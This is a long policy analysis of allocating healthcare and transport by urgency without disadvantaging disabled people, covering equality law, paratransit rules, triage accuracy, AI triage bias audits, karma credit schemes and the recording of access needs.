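A British hospital can generally rank patients by urgency, because urgency isn't a protected characteristic and access according to clinical need is one of the NHS's founding principles. But the way it measures urgency could be unlawful. Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* bans indirect discrimination, which means applying a practice to everyone that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the hospital can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

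Suppose a hospital scores urgency from a five-minute phone call, which makes people with aphasia seem less urgent than they are. Treating the sickest people soonest is a legitimate aim, but the phone call would be hard to justify as proportionate if a short written form or a relative's account gave a more accurate score at little cost. Section 15 adds a related claim for people a body treats unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, such as a record of missed appointments. The body has the same defence, and can also argue that it couldn't reasonably have known about the disability.

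Claimants don't need to explain why a rule disadvantages them. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they could rely on the difference in pass rates. Statistics showing that a predictive model disadvantages a group may therefore be enough to start a case, even if neither side can say which part of the model is responsible.

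American law more specifically bans one way of counting benefit. The legal aid group Nassau Suffolk Law Services summarises the 2024 section 504 rule as prohibiting any tool that discounts the value of extending a life because of disability, when this denies or limits a service. A ventilator score that gave a disabled patient fewer QALYs than another patient for the same extra years would break it. This ban concerns life extension, so it doesn't cover a scale for how much a hip replacement improves someone's walking, but the more general ban on biased treatment decisions would. The general ban applies to transplants, life-sustaining care and crisis standards of care (the rules hospitals adopt when they run out of beds or staff), according to Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024).

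These bans survived the litigation over the rule, but its integration provisions did not. Texas and other states had sued over the "integration mandate", the requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, which often means at home. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that states needn't provide services that help disabled people stay in their homes (Armour, 2026, *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump’s DOJ Questions Legal Protections*). The government then stopped defending the regulation, and on 23 September a federal court in Texas struck down the integration provisions.

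LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the vacated provisions, and the sections on treatment decisions and life extension are not among them. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by disability rights and legal groups, confirms that the order does not change the rest of the 2024 rule. A later HHS rule, which DREDF condemned on 2 November, removes section 504 protection from people with gender dysphoria.

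The order matters most for home care. If a state's formula gives someone so few hours of care that they have to move into a nursing home, they can still sue under the ADA and *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court treated unjustified institutionalisation as discrimination. But they can no longer rely on the HHS regulation, and the federal government is unlikely to take their side.

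A second health rule, the 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which it defines to include paper flowcharts as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals that take federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use disability, race, sex or age as an input, such as a spreadsheet that subtracts points for dementia, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

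Federal enforcement against disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another, has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, so the change didn't repeal any disability protection, and disabled people can still sue over criteria that needlessly screen them out. But federal investigators are now less likely to look into an allocation formula that works badly for Black patients with kidney disease, for example.

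### Why a scheduler can't put dialysis before the cinema

US paratransit law goes further and bans ranking by purpose, which rules out the most obvious way to take account of urgency. Every public operator of ordinary buses must run a paratransit service comparable to them. The Transportation Department's conditions, as they stood in August 2026, are in eCFR's *Paratransit as a Complement to Fixed Route Service*. The main ones for a scheduler are in section 37.131:

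- An eligible rider who asks today must get a trip tomorrow, at any time of day when the buses run.
- The operator may negotiate the pickup time, but can't make anyone leave more than an hour before or after the time they wanted.
- It can't cap the number of trips per person, keep a waiting list or run the service so that it often refuses trips, arrives very late or takes far too long.
- It can't impose "restrictions or priorities based on trip purpose".

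Suppose 40 people ask for a 9 o'clock pickup tomorrow and the vans can carry 36 in that hour. Ten of the 40 are going to dialysis, and a few are going to a morning film. A hospital would rank them by urgency. The paratransit scheduler may offer some riders 8.15 or 9.50 instead, and may consider who has a fixed arrival time, but it may not refuse the filmgoers because they are going to a film. If the hours on either side are also full, four people get no ride, and choosing them without regard to purpose would, on average, leave out one dialysis patient. Repeated refusals of this kind would themselves break the rule, and the operator would have to find more vans.

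The main argument for the ban is that the service is meant to be comparable to a bus, and bus drivers don't ask passengers why they are travelling. The department's own commentary tells operators not to ask either. A priority for medical trips would also reduce the pressure on operators to buy vans, because the refused trips would be visits to friends, church and the cinema, and hospitals would not complain about those. Over the years, disabled people would end up with a service that took them only to the doctor.

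But a rider who misses dialysis can be dangerously ill within days, a far greater loss than missing a film, which they can usually see the next week. The ban on priorities works well when there are enough seats, but seats can run short when vans break down or drivers fall ill. The regulation excuses an operator for late or missed trips when the cause is outside its control, but it makes no exception to the ban on those days.

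The strongest practical answer to this objection is the exception for subscription service, which means standing bookings for regular trips. The Federal Transit Administration gives dialysis as an example, along with work, school and religious services.

| What the operator does | Next-day trips | Subscription trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority by trip purpose | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keeps a waiting list | Forbidden | Allowed |
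| Limits the number of trips | Forbidden | Allowed |

Subscriptions can't take more than half the trips available at a given time of day unless there is spare capacity. An operator can therefore give dialysis patients priority for these standing bookings, so most of them will never compete with people booking trips to the cinema. This doesn't help a patient who needs a single urgent appointment tomorrow. As the rule is worded, an operator could also run a same-day service for medical trips, because the conditions apply only to the service that the law requires.

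Operators that can't afford to comply may ask for a waiver, and under the regulation they should then first consider cutting the number of trips for each person. The same cap would affect riders differently, because dialysis three times a week takes about 26 one-way trips a month. A cap of 20 would make that patient miss three sessions but would not affect someone who goes out once a week. The ban on priorities is easy to defend where operators meet the capacity requirement, but much harder to defend where they don't or where a waiver excuses them from it.

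### Review by a person

Paratransit riders have a right to appeal decisions about whether they can use the service, but no equivalent right over pickup times. The operator must give written reasons when it turns someone down, and an applicant who has waited 21 days for a decision can ride until one arrives. Somebody who wasn't involved in the refusal must hear the appeal. Riders facing suspension for missing trips have the same right to appeal, and the suspension can't start until the appeal ends.

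In England, the usual way to challenge a public body's rule is judicial review. As Stockwell explains, the court examines whether the decision was lawful and the process fair, reasonable and proportionate, and it can order the body to start again. This can remove a bad rule, but it is slow and doesn't immediately move a patient up a waiting list.

Data protection law is closer to what an individual needs. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on significant decisions made with no meaningful human involvement, but people must be able to learn of the decision, make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Decisions that rely on health data still face tighter limits and generally need explicit consent or a basis in law. Most rules that take account of disability use health data, so a hospital that wants software to rank its waiting list without human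 involvement should start from those limits.

The EU regulates the software as well. Its AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and the list includes three kinds of public allocation:

- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce or withdraw them
- systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, fire crews and ambulances
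- systems for triaging emergency patients

The Act doesn't name software that orders a hip replacement waiting list, and whether the first heading covers it depends on whether ordering a list counts as judging eligibility. For the systems it does name, the Act requires human oversight and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before a public body first uses them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date worth confirming in the consolidated text before signing a contract.

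The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a hospital in Lyon could avoid these duties by using a points table. The hospital would still come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whatever the technology. Having a clerk approve each result may not be enough to avoid that restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A nurse's approval would be poor evidence that a person made the decision if the nurse had never departed from the computer's ranking.

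## Measuring urgency

A public body can find out how urgent someone's need is in two ways. An official can measure it from facts such as pulse, test results or diagnosis, or users can signal it by giving something up when their need is greatest. Hospitals nearly always measure urgency. The idea of signalling comes mostly from research on roads and electricity, where nobody can examine a driver, for example, to check whether a trip is urgent.

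Ranking the same people by urgency, severity or expected benefit can give three different orders. For example, Nora, Omar and Ruth are waiting for one clinic slot. Nora has had constant pain since a spinal injury years ago, Omar has an infected hand that is getting worse, and Ruth has a cataract. Their health is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Score today | Points lost per week of waiting | Score after treatment | Gain over today |
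|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Omar | 70 | 5 | 90 | 20 |
| Ruth | 50 | 0.2 | 90 | 40 |

The order by severity is Nora, Ruth, Omar. By urgency it is Omar, Ruth, Nora, and by gain it is Ruth, Omar, Nora. The figures in the gain column also depend on what treatment is compared with. After ten weeks without treatment Omar would be at 20, so treating him now would leave him 70 points better off by then than if he went untreated, compared with 42 for Ruth. A rule that uses "expected benefit" therefore has to specify whether the benefit is measured against the patient's condition today or their expected condition without treatment.

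### From findings to a class

More than 70% of US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. When a patient arrives, the nurse typically records temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, a pain score from 0 to 10 that the patient supplies, and the main complaint in a few words. The nurse then works through these steps:

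1. If the patient needs a life-saving intervention at once, such as a breathing tube, the level is 1.
2. If the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, the level is 2.
3. Otherwise the nurse estimates how many types of resource the patient will use, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more types mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
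4. Before settling on level 3, the nurse checks the vital signs, and may move the patient up to level 2 if they are dangerous.

The resource question helps a department plan its work, but it doesn't measure urgency. A stable patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray goes ahead of one who needs only a prescription. A designer who used the five levels as an urgency score for another service would also import that workload estimate.

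Surgical priority codes are closer to urgency in the strict sense. English hospitals use a set that the Federation of Surgical Specialty Associations drew up during the COVID-19 pandemic. P1a means surgery within 24 hours, P1b within 72 hours, P2 within a month and P3 within three months, while P4 operations can wait longer. The surgeon bases the code mainly on the condition and the operation, so a perforated bowel is P1a and many cancers are P2. The code is therefore quick to apply and easy to check, but two people with the same worn hip will usually get the same code, even if one of them can no longer get out of bed alone.

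### How often staff get it wrong

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the level nurses chose with the treatment patients went on to receive in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. By that test, nurses misplaced 32.2% of patients, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Few patients are critically ill, so a low overall rate of underrating can coexist with a serious problem among those who are. Nurses had put only 66% of critically ill patients in the top two levels.

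Some of these errors look avoidable. Nearly 12,000 of the patients placed too low needed concentrated sugar for low blood glucose, and over half of them were on insulin or a similar diabetes drug, which a nurse could have asked about on arrival. The rate of patients placed too low also varied threefold between departments.

Those figures come from different patients, so they don't show how much nurses disagree about the same one. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* does show this, because 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals each rated the same 30 written cases. Of their ratings, 59.6% were correct, 26.8% were too low and 13.6% were too high. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* reports an error rate of 17% at a Brazilian hospital, where the doctors who had treated the patients judged the ratings.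 According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, the American College of Surgeons suggests that trauma services should place no more than about 5% of patients too low, and accepts 25% to 35% too high.

The range from 17% to 40% partly reflects different ways of measuring urgency. Judging urgency by later treatment is the most practical method for millions of records, but it fails to detect a kind of error that matters for disabled patients. If staff miss an illness on arrival and continue to miss it, the patient goes home untreated and the low urgency level looks correct in the record.

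### When staff put symptoms down to a disability

Clinicians make the error called diagnostic overshadowing when they attribute a new symptom to a disability or mental illness that the patient already has. For example, a man of 40 with a learning disability who speaks little might arrive with appendicitis, rocking and hitting the wall. He can't give a pain score, so the nurse leaves it blank. Because the nurse takes the rocking for his normal behaviour, he doesn't count as newly confused or in severe distress at step 2. He pushes the blood pressure cuff away, so there are no vital signs to correct the mistake at step 4, and he ends up at level 4 even though appendicitis can kill him.

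The answer at step 2 would change if a support worker said that the patient is usually calm, or if the triage form recorded how he differs from his usual state instead of how he seems. Thresholds can also mislead. Someone with a high spinal cord injury often has low resting blood pressure, so a systolic reading of 140, which is ordinary for most adults, can be a sign of a dangerous surge.

Several studies show that overshadowing happens. In *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 39 doctors and nurses at four UK hospitals, who described cases in which a patient's mental illness had led to misdiagnosis or late treatment. In *The challenges in monitoring and preventing patient safety incidents*, NHS staff and carers gave examples involving people with intellectual disabilities, with outcomes from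 no known harm to serious harm. They also stressed the difficulty of communicating about symptoms. *A Comparison of Medical and Psychobehavioral Emergency Department Visits* reports that emergency staff feel poorly trained for these patients and have little time to get to know them.

Interviews can't show how often this happens, and under-triage rates for disabled patients are hard to find in this literature. The nearest proxy in the Californian records is a score for other illnesses. Nurses rated 4.4% of the patients with the highest scores as less urgent than they were, compared with 3.0% of those with the lowest. The comparison is crude because chronic illness and disability overlap only partly, and the true gap could be wider because of the blind spot described above.

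### Software that triages

The largest recent trial is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026). A busy emergency department randomised 18,000 adults equally between AI-supported triage, the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale. Complications affected 4.4% of patients in the AI group and 10.3% in the Manchester group, and the AI group's odds of dying in the department were 61% lower. Randomisation makes this much better evidence than a comparison of old records, but the effect is very large for a change in how staff order a queue, so other hospitals should run their own trials before counting on it.

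Most other evaluations use past cases or written ones. Lansiaux (2025), in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*, applied three models to seven months of French emergency records. A language-model tool outscored the nurses on a composite measure, 2.5 to −4.3, but that measure doesn't show how many sick people each method would have left waiting. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how often three chatbots rated urgency too low, based on 150 answers from each to questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage in general practice, found that results varied widely and that the studies attributed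 no serious harm to the software.

| Who did the triage | Cases | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian nurses | 5.3 million real visits | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| Swiss nurses | 30 written cases each | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 150 answers on breathing problems | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 150 answers on breathing problems | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 150 answers on breathing problems | 13.3% | 7.3% |
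| AI tools in general practice | several studies | 2% to 17.2% | 8% to 29% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different cases and standards. They suggest that, on paper cases, a good chatbot given a clear written account of the symptoms makes errors no more often than trained nurses. Many disabled patients can't supply a clear account, and the evidence doesn't cover them.

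Researchers have tested whether models treat people differently when only their description changes. In *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) is a similar audit. The method would also suit disability. A tester could add "uses a wheelchair" or "has a learning disability" to a case of chest pain and see whether the level falls.

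*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations and found that they stuck to the first complaint when later evidence should have changed their assessment. This could lead a model to misjudge a patient whose referral begins "autistic man, agitated". *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) used emergency records from a Boston hospital and kept only visits with every triage field filled in. This is a normal way to clean data, but it excludes anyone who couldn't state a pain score.

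### Past cost as a measure of need

Models can also fail because their designers chose the wrong thing to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Ranking by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7%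 to 46.5%.

The software predicted cost accurately, so it would have passed a check on accuracy alone. For disabled people, using cost to measure urgency could lead to errors in both directions. Patients who miss appointments have lower costs and so look healthier, while someone with a stable condition and an expensive ventilator at home would look urgent. In neither case is cost a good guide to what another month of waiting would do to the patient.

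### Asking people how urgent it is

Users often know things no official can measure, such as that today's trip is to a job interview. The simplest way to find out is to ask. But anyone who gains a place by answering "very urgent" has a reason to say so every time, and once everybody does, officials learn nothing from the answers.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version that the economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. It applies to a single allocation without money and with at least three possible results. It seems reasonable to require that nobody can gain by lying, and that the rule never picks a result when another would help someone and hurt no one. The only rules that meet both conditions are random dictatorships, which pick a person by lottery, grant that person's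 favourite result, then pick another person to settle what is left. For seats on a bus, this amounts to a plain lottery.

The theorem assumes that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Many don't, and the Coventry participants worried less about cheating as their workshops went on. But honest users lose most when a few others exaggerate, and a disabled person used to being told not to make a fuss may well understate how urgent their need is.

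Charging money restores the incentive to be truthful, since a driver with nothing urgent to do won't pay $20 to save ten minutes. But a rich driver might, while a cleaner who is about to lose her job can't. US express toll lanes are nicknamed "Lexus lanes". New York's congestion charge, an idea from 1952, began in January 2025 after long resistance, which included concern for people who depend on driving in from the outer boroughs. The peak price was $9 instead of the proposed $15. Giving everyone an equal stock of tradable credits still favours the rich because, as *CARMA* (2022) points out, richer travellers buy more of them.

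### How a karma scheme works

A karma scheme uses credits that nobody can buy or sell. Users bid credits for a place, the highest bidders get in, and the system divides the credits they spend among everyone at the end of the day. Users therefore have to bid low on ordinary days to have enough credits to outbid others on important ones, which gives them a reason to judge honestly which days matter.

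In a two-day version, there is room for half the users each day, each user has one token, and each day has a 50% chance of being urgent for any given user. Elokda and colleagues show that if an urgent trip matters more than three times as much as an ordinary one, a user's best plan is to use the token on the first day only if that day is urgent, whatever other users do.

In the full model, each user has an urgency number *u* that changes from day to day and multiplies what a place is worth. This is a broader idea than urgency in the sense used for patients, as it covers anything that makes today matter more than other days. Each user also has an access weight *w*, which sets their share of the returned credits:

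credits tomorrow = credits today − payment + (*w* ÷ everyone's weights added together) × all payments

The goal is to maximise the sum of *w* × log(average gain), where gain is the improvement over having no scheme. The logarithm falls without limit as a user's gain approaches zero, so the best allocation gives every user some gain. Because of the logarithm, multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten only adds a constant to the total and changes no decision, so nobody benefits from inflating their urgency scale.

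### The example with 9,000 drivers

Elokda and colleagues apply this to a highway that 9,000 drivers use every morning. It carries 60 cars a minute, so the rush hour lasts 150 minutes, or ten 15-minute slots. Priority lanes take 12 of the 60 cars a minute, or 180 per slot and 1,800 a morning. Everyone wants the 9.00 slot. A driver's discomfort rises by one point for each slot earlier than that. It is four points for the single later slot, at 9.15, and eight for the ordinary lanes. These points are multiplied by the driver's urgency that day.

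Four equal groups of drivers have the same average urgency of 2 but different patterns. One group has an urgency of 2 every day. Another has 9 on one day in eight and 1 on the rest.

If the places are split equally each morning, every driver has a 2% chance of each slot and gets into the priority lanes one day in five. Averaged over the slots, that saves 1.6 points a day out of 16. Because this allocation ignores urgency, both groups can gain by trading. Suppose a driver from the changeable group gives a constant driver three 8.00 places on ordinary days in return for one 9.00 place on an urgent day. She loses 12 points and gains 72, while the constant driver loses 16 and gains 24. Bidding with karma produces trades like this without the two meeting, since 9.00 places require more credits than 8.00 ones. In the calculated result, drivers with rare urgent days take a larger share of the best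 slots, and drivers with constant urgency get more of the less popular ones.

A planner who could see everyone's urgency and served the most urgent drivers first would never admit the constant group, because there are always enough drivers with urgency above 2 to fill the lanes.

### If most of your trips are urgent

The scheme relies on people saving credits on ordinary days, and someone who goes to dialysis three times a week and to a pain clinic and physiotherapy on other days has few ordinary days. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) simulates this case, with users competing in pairs for one place. Most users were highly urgent 10% of the time. A tenth of the population, which the paper calls "invaders" after a term in evolutionary game theory, were highly urgent half the time.

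| | Share of contests won by most users | Share won by the often-urgent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Karma | 50.7% | 43.6% |
| Planner who sees everyone's urgency | 48.0% | 68.0% |

The people with the most urgent trips won less often than everybody else. Even if they spent every win on an urgent trip, they would lose at least one urgent contest in eight, while the others had more than enough wins to cover their own urgent trips. The paper presents this as a strength, because nobody can get more by claiming to be in a constant rush.

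Elokda and colleagues argue that urgency should be compared only between one person's days, not between people. That is a good way to handle claims of urgency from a man who is always late but a poor way to handle them from a dialysis patient, and the model can't distinguish between the two. The case for giving Joan priority over Peter depends on comparing urgency between people, which this approach rules out.

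Access weights are the model's way of putting it back. When there is only one thing to bid for, a user's long-run share depends on the weight alone, however urgent their days are. Consider a transport service with 1,000 users who all want to travel every day and 500 places. With equal weights everyone travels on half their days. For a user with eight urgent days in ten, that means missing at least three of the eight. Giving such users a weight of 1.6 has these effects:

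| Users with a weight of 1.6 | Days they travel | Days everyone else travels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in this group | 50% |
| 50 | 78% | 49% |
| 300 | 68% | 42% |

If few people need the larger weight, it nearly solves the problem and barely reduces how often the others travel. If 300 people need it, the weight would have to be about 2.2 for them to travel on 80% of days again, and the others would travel on 37% of days.

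To set the weights, however, a public body would need to assess who makes mostly urgent trips. Applicants would then have the same reason to exaggerate that karma was meant to remove, though an assessor could check a standing dialysis schedule more easily than daily claims of urgency. Weights also reflect average urgency, so a user who has had three bad weeks in a row may have no credits left in the fourth. For trips where a refusal could put someone in hospital, a guaranteed booking outside the bidding is safer than any weight. Karma has an advantage for disability transport in the United States, where the law bans priorities based on trip purpose, because users don't have to say where they are going. But it would still be a way of refusing trips, which the same law also limits.

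### What people have tried

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test with people, an online experiment with 400 paid participants in groups of 20, paired at random for 50 rounds. Each participant started with 9 credits, saw a private urgency number each round and had ten seconds to bid. Groups mostly did better than under random allocation, with a median gain of about 5% when urgent rounds were frequent and mild, and 9% when they were rare and serious. When participants were ranked by outcome, nine-tenths did better than those at the same rank under random allocation. Limiting participants to bidding either nothing or half their credits worked as well as letting them bid freely.

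The bottom tenth did worse than under a lottery. Many had dropped out, and the system then bid zero for them. Others bid about the same whether or not the round was urgent. Active participants also ran out of time in roughly one round in ten. This is noise in a paid experiment, but in a public service the people who run out of time would include those who type slowly, use a screen reader or find the rules hard to follow, and a default bid of zero would shut them out. The researchers collected no data on who the participants were, and they gave all members of a group the same pattern of urgency, so the experiment can't show how a mostly urgent user would fare. Elokda and colleagues now suggest software that bids on the user's behalf.

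Outside the laboratory, the best example is Feeding America, a network of US food banks. Food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and every day the system returns the spent shares to them in proportion to the number of clients each one serves. Donations began to move much more freely, and the food banks regarded the system as fair. It has two advantages that a service for individuals would lack, because the bidders are organisations with staff and their client numbers provide a weight that someone can check.

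Newer work has not yet been put into practice. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) proposes the scheme for charging points, with a fixed price for the electricity. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) studied the general idea of favoring people who yielded earlier. They proved that a rule that ignores users' identities can combine this with full efficiency or with a guarantee that no one gains by lying, but not with both.

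## Recording disability and access needs

An allocation rule can take account of an access need only if someone has recorded it in a form the booking software can use. For example, a patient who needs a hoist could be first in line for a hip replacement and still be sent home without the operation because nobody had told the theatre about the hoist.

Her diagnosis isn't such a form, because it doesn't show a scheduler what to provide. Entries like these do:

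- step-free entry
- 40 minutes instead of 20
- a hoist
- space for someone to accompany the patient

US paratransit rules take the same approach. According to the Federal Transit Administration's *How is paratransit eligibility determined?*, eligibility depends on whether the person can use the ordinary bus, and having a disability is not enough on its own.

Some functional entries mean little outside the service that made them. An eye clinic's entry of "40 minutes" doesn't help a dentist decide how long to allow. "Needs one person's help to move from wheelchair to couch" is more useful in a shared record, because each service can work out the time for itself.

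### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it holds | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Needs as the person describes them | Answer a question, if somebody asks it |
| NHS Reasonable Adjustment Digital Flag | Adjustments, with impairments and conditions optional | Tell one service, then confirm the details from time to time |
| US paratransit assessment | Which trips the person can make by bus | Fill in a form, and often attend an interview and a physical test |
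| Blue Badge (UK disabled parking permit) | Whether the person holds a permit | Reapply about every three years, with proof of a benefit or a further assessment |

Asking people directly is the cheapest way to find out what they need, and they usually know what went wrong at their last appointment. However, 82% of the more than 200 people covered in Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Our report is helping make health appointments more accessible* (2026) said that nobody had asked about adjustments before their appointment. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true figure could be lower.

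Some people can't record their needs because they can't use the form. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Accessible healthcare in a digital NHS* (2026) summarises a parliamentary group's survey about blind and partially sighted people's use of the NHS App. Only 3.1% of respondents rated the app fully accessible, and 53% rated it inaccessible or slightly accessible. The government wants the app to be the main way into the NHS by 2028. If patients have to enter their needs in the app, many of those with the greatest needs won't be able to.

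The reasonable adjustment digital flag is a marker on a national record that any publicly funded health or care service in England can see. It is meant to spare people from repeating their access needs. NHS England's *The reasonable adjustment digital flag action checklist* gave providers until 30 September 2026 to comply fully, and suggests recording no more than ten adjustments per person. Staff don't have to record the underlying condition, but they must enter a code for an impairment with a substantial, long-term effect before other services can see the information. Someone with a leg in plaster for eight weeks would therefore have to rely on a local note.

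Older hospital records missed most people with an intellectual disability. *Recording of intellectual disability in general hospitals in England 2006–2019* (Sheehan, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,477 adults whom a specialist London service had diagnosed with an intellectual disability. Hospitals recorded the disability in 2.9% of their 27,314 admissions, or 27.7% if a vaguer code for learning difficulties is included. Hospitals were less likely to record a mild disability than a severe one, and a mild disability is also harder for a busy nurse to notice without a record.

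These records predate the national flag. *Predictors and outcomes of recognition of intellectual disability for adults*, a study of hospitals in New South Wales, also notes that a missing code doesn't prove the ward was unaware of the disability. Still, England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, found that existing alert flags and care passports could be unreliable and that staff often got the information from friends and family instead. Flags can also wrongly include people, mainly because they go out of date, and the checklist suggests a review after about 12 months.

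The Federal Transit Administration's *ADA Paratransit Eligibility* describes three sources that operators can combine when assessing an applicant: the applicant's own account, a professional who knows the applicant, and a test of functional ability. HDI Learning's *Eligibility Determination* (2019) warns that functional tests can't evaluate some disabilities, such as seizure disorders and psychiatric conditions. The tests also show how someone managed on one day, when they may have been doing better than usual.

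The federal guidance limits what operators can demand of applicants. Operators can't charge a fee and must provide free transport to the assessment, and the agency considers it burdensome to require an interview and a test on different days. But the 21-day limit on decisions starts only when the applicant has finished both. An applicant who waits ten days for an appointment can therefore wait a month before riding.

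People in England who receive certain benefits or are registered blind can get a Blue Badge without further assessment by their council, but they still have to apply. *Blue Badge scheme statistics* (2026) reports that only 37% of the 3.22 million people who could skip the assessment held a badge in March 2025, down from 46% in 2020. Some of those without a badge don't travel by car, so they may not need one. But a hospital that relied on the badge alone to identify disabled patients would miss most of the 3.22 million.

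Leicestershire County Council's *Blue Badge applications* (2026) shows that refusals rose from 361 in 2022 (2.5% of decisions) to 1,270 in 2025 (7.1%). The council's most common reason was that the applicant didn't meet the criteria, but this doesn't show how many of those applicants needed a badge.

Wrongful approvals are even harder to count. The 2021 edition of *Blue Badge scheme statistics* reported 698 prosecutions for misuse in a year when people held 2.35 million badges. Misuse often means that someone else borrowed a valid badge, so prosecutions are a poor measure of badges issued in error. The government then stopped collecting the figures, partly because of their poor quality, according to *Disability, accessibility and Blue Badge statistics*. Much of the harm from any errors falls on other disabled drivers. Disabled Motoring UK's *The Latest DfT Figures for the Blue Badge Scheme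 in England* (2026) argues that the growing number of badges is increasing pressure on accessible parking bays.

### Why disability is harder to record than age

Disability is harder to record in a database than date of birth, which never changes and which nearly everyone will give to a hospital.

Access needs can vary by the day. Someone with multiple sclerosis may walk to the bus stop on Monday and be unable to leave the house on Thursday, so a single entry will be wrong on one of those days. A better record lists the person's usual needs and their needs on a bad day, and lets them say on the morning of the service which applies.

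Disabled people also fall into many small groups with different needs. Ten yes-or-no needs can combine in 1,024 ways, and a local clinic will have at most one patient with most of these combinations. An average for "disabled patients" describes hardly any of them, and such small groups make it difficult to audit a rule's results.

Many people don't disclose a disability. Coutts and Blackman (2026) note in *National Disability Employment Awareness Month* that nearly a quarter of the US population reports one. They think the real share is higher because some people don't disclose theirs and others have only temporary difficulties.

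Standard questionnaires can also fit disabled people badly. *Systematic literature review on biopsychosocial factors in the surgical waiting list* (Silva-Aravena, Morales and López Canales, 2026) covers 71 studies of how hospitals could order patients for planned surgery. Pain was the most common factor. About 20 studies considered limits on daily activities, ten considered mobility or paralysis, and ten considered personal care such as washing and eating. The review gives a factor one point for each study that mentions it, so the counts show how often researchers considered a factor, not how much weight it should have.

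Many of the studies measured mobility and self-care with the EQ-5D-3L, a questionnaire with three possible answers on each topic. The mobility answers are no problems in walking about, some problems, and confined to bed. Joan would probably tick the middle answer both before and after her operation, so her answers would not show the improvement. Her self-care answers might show it if she could also wash and dress more easily.

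The Oxford hip and knee scores cover trouble caused by the joint, which helps to separate the effects of Joan's hip from those of her stroke. But several of their questions are about walking, limping or stairs, which a stroke can also affect. A hospital using either questionnaire could add a question about what the patient can now do only with help.

Six of the studies in the review counted difficulty in reaching a hospital. Awarding priority points for this treats an access need as a reason for earlier treatment. The hospital could send a car without changing the order of the list.

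### Eligible for some trips but not others

US paratransit operators can grant conditional eligibility to people whose needs vary, covering only the trips that they can't make by bus. The Federal Transit Administration's *Sample Conditional ADA Paratransit Eligibility Letter* suggests conditions for someone in a manual wheelchair, including a journey of more than four blocks to or from a stop, steep hills, snow or ice, and pavements without kerb ramps. Any one of these is enough to make a trip eligible.

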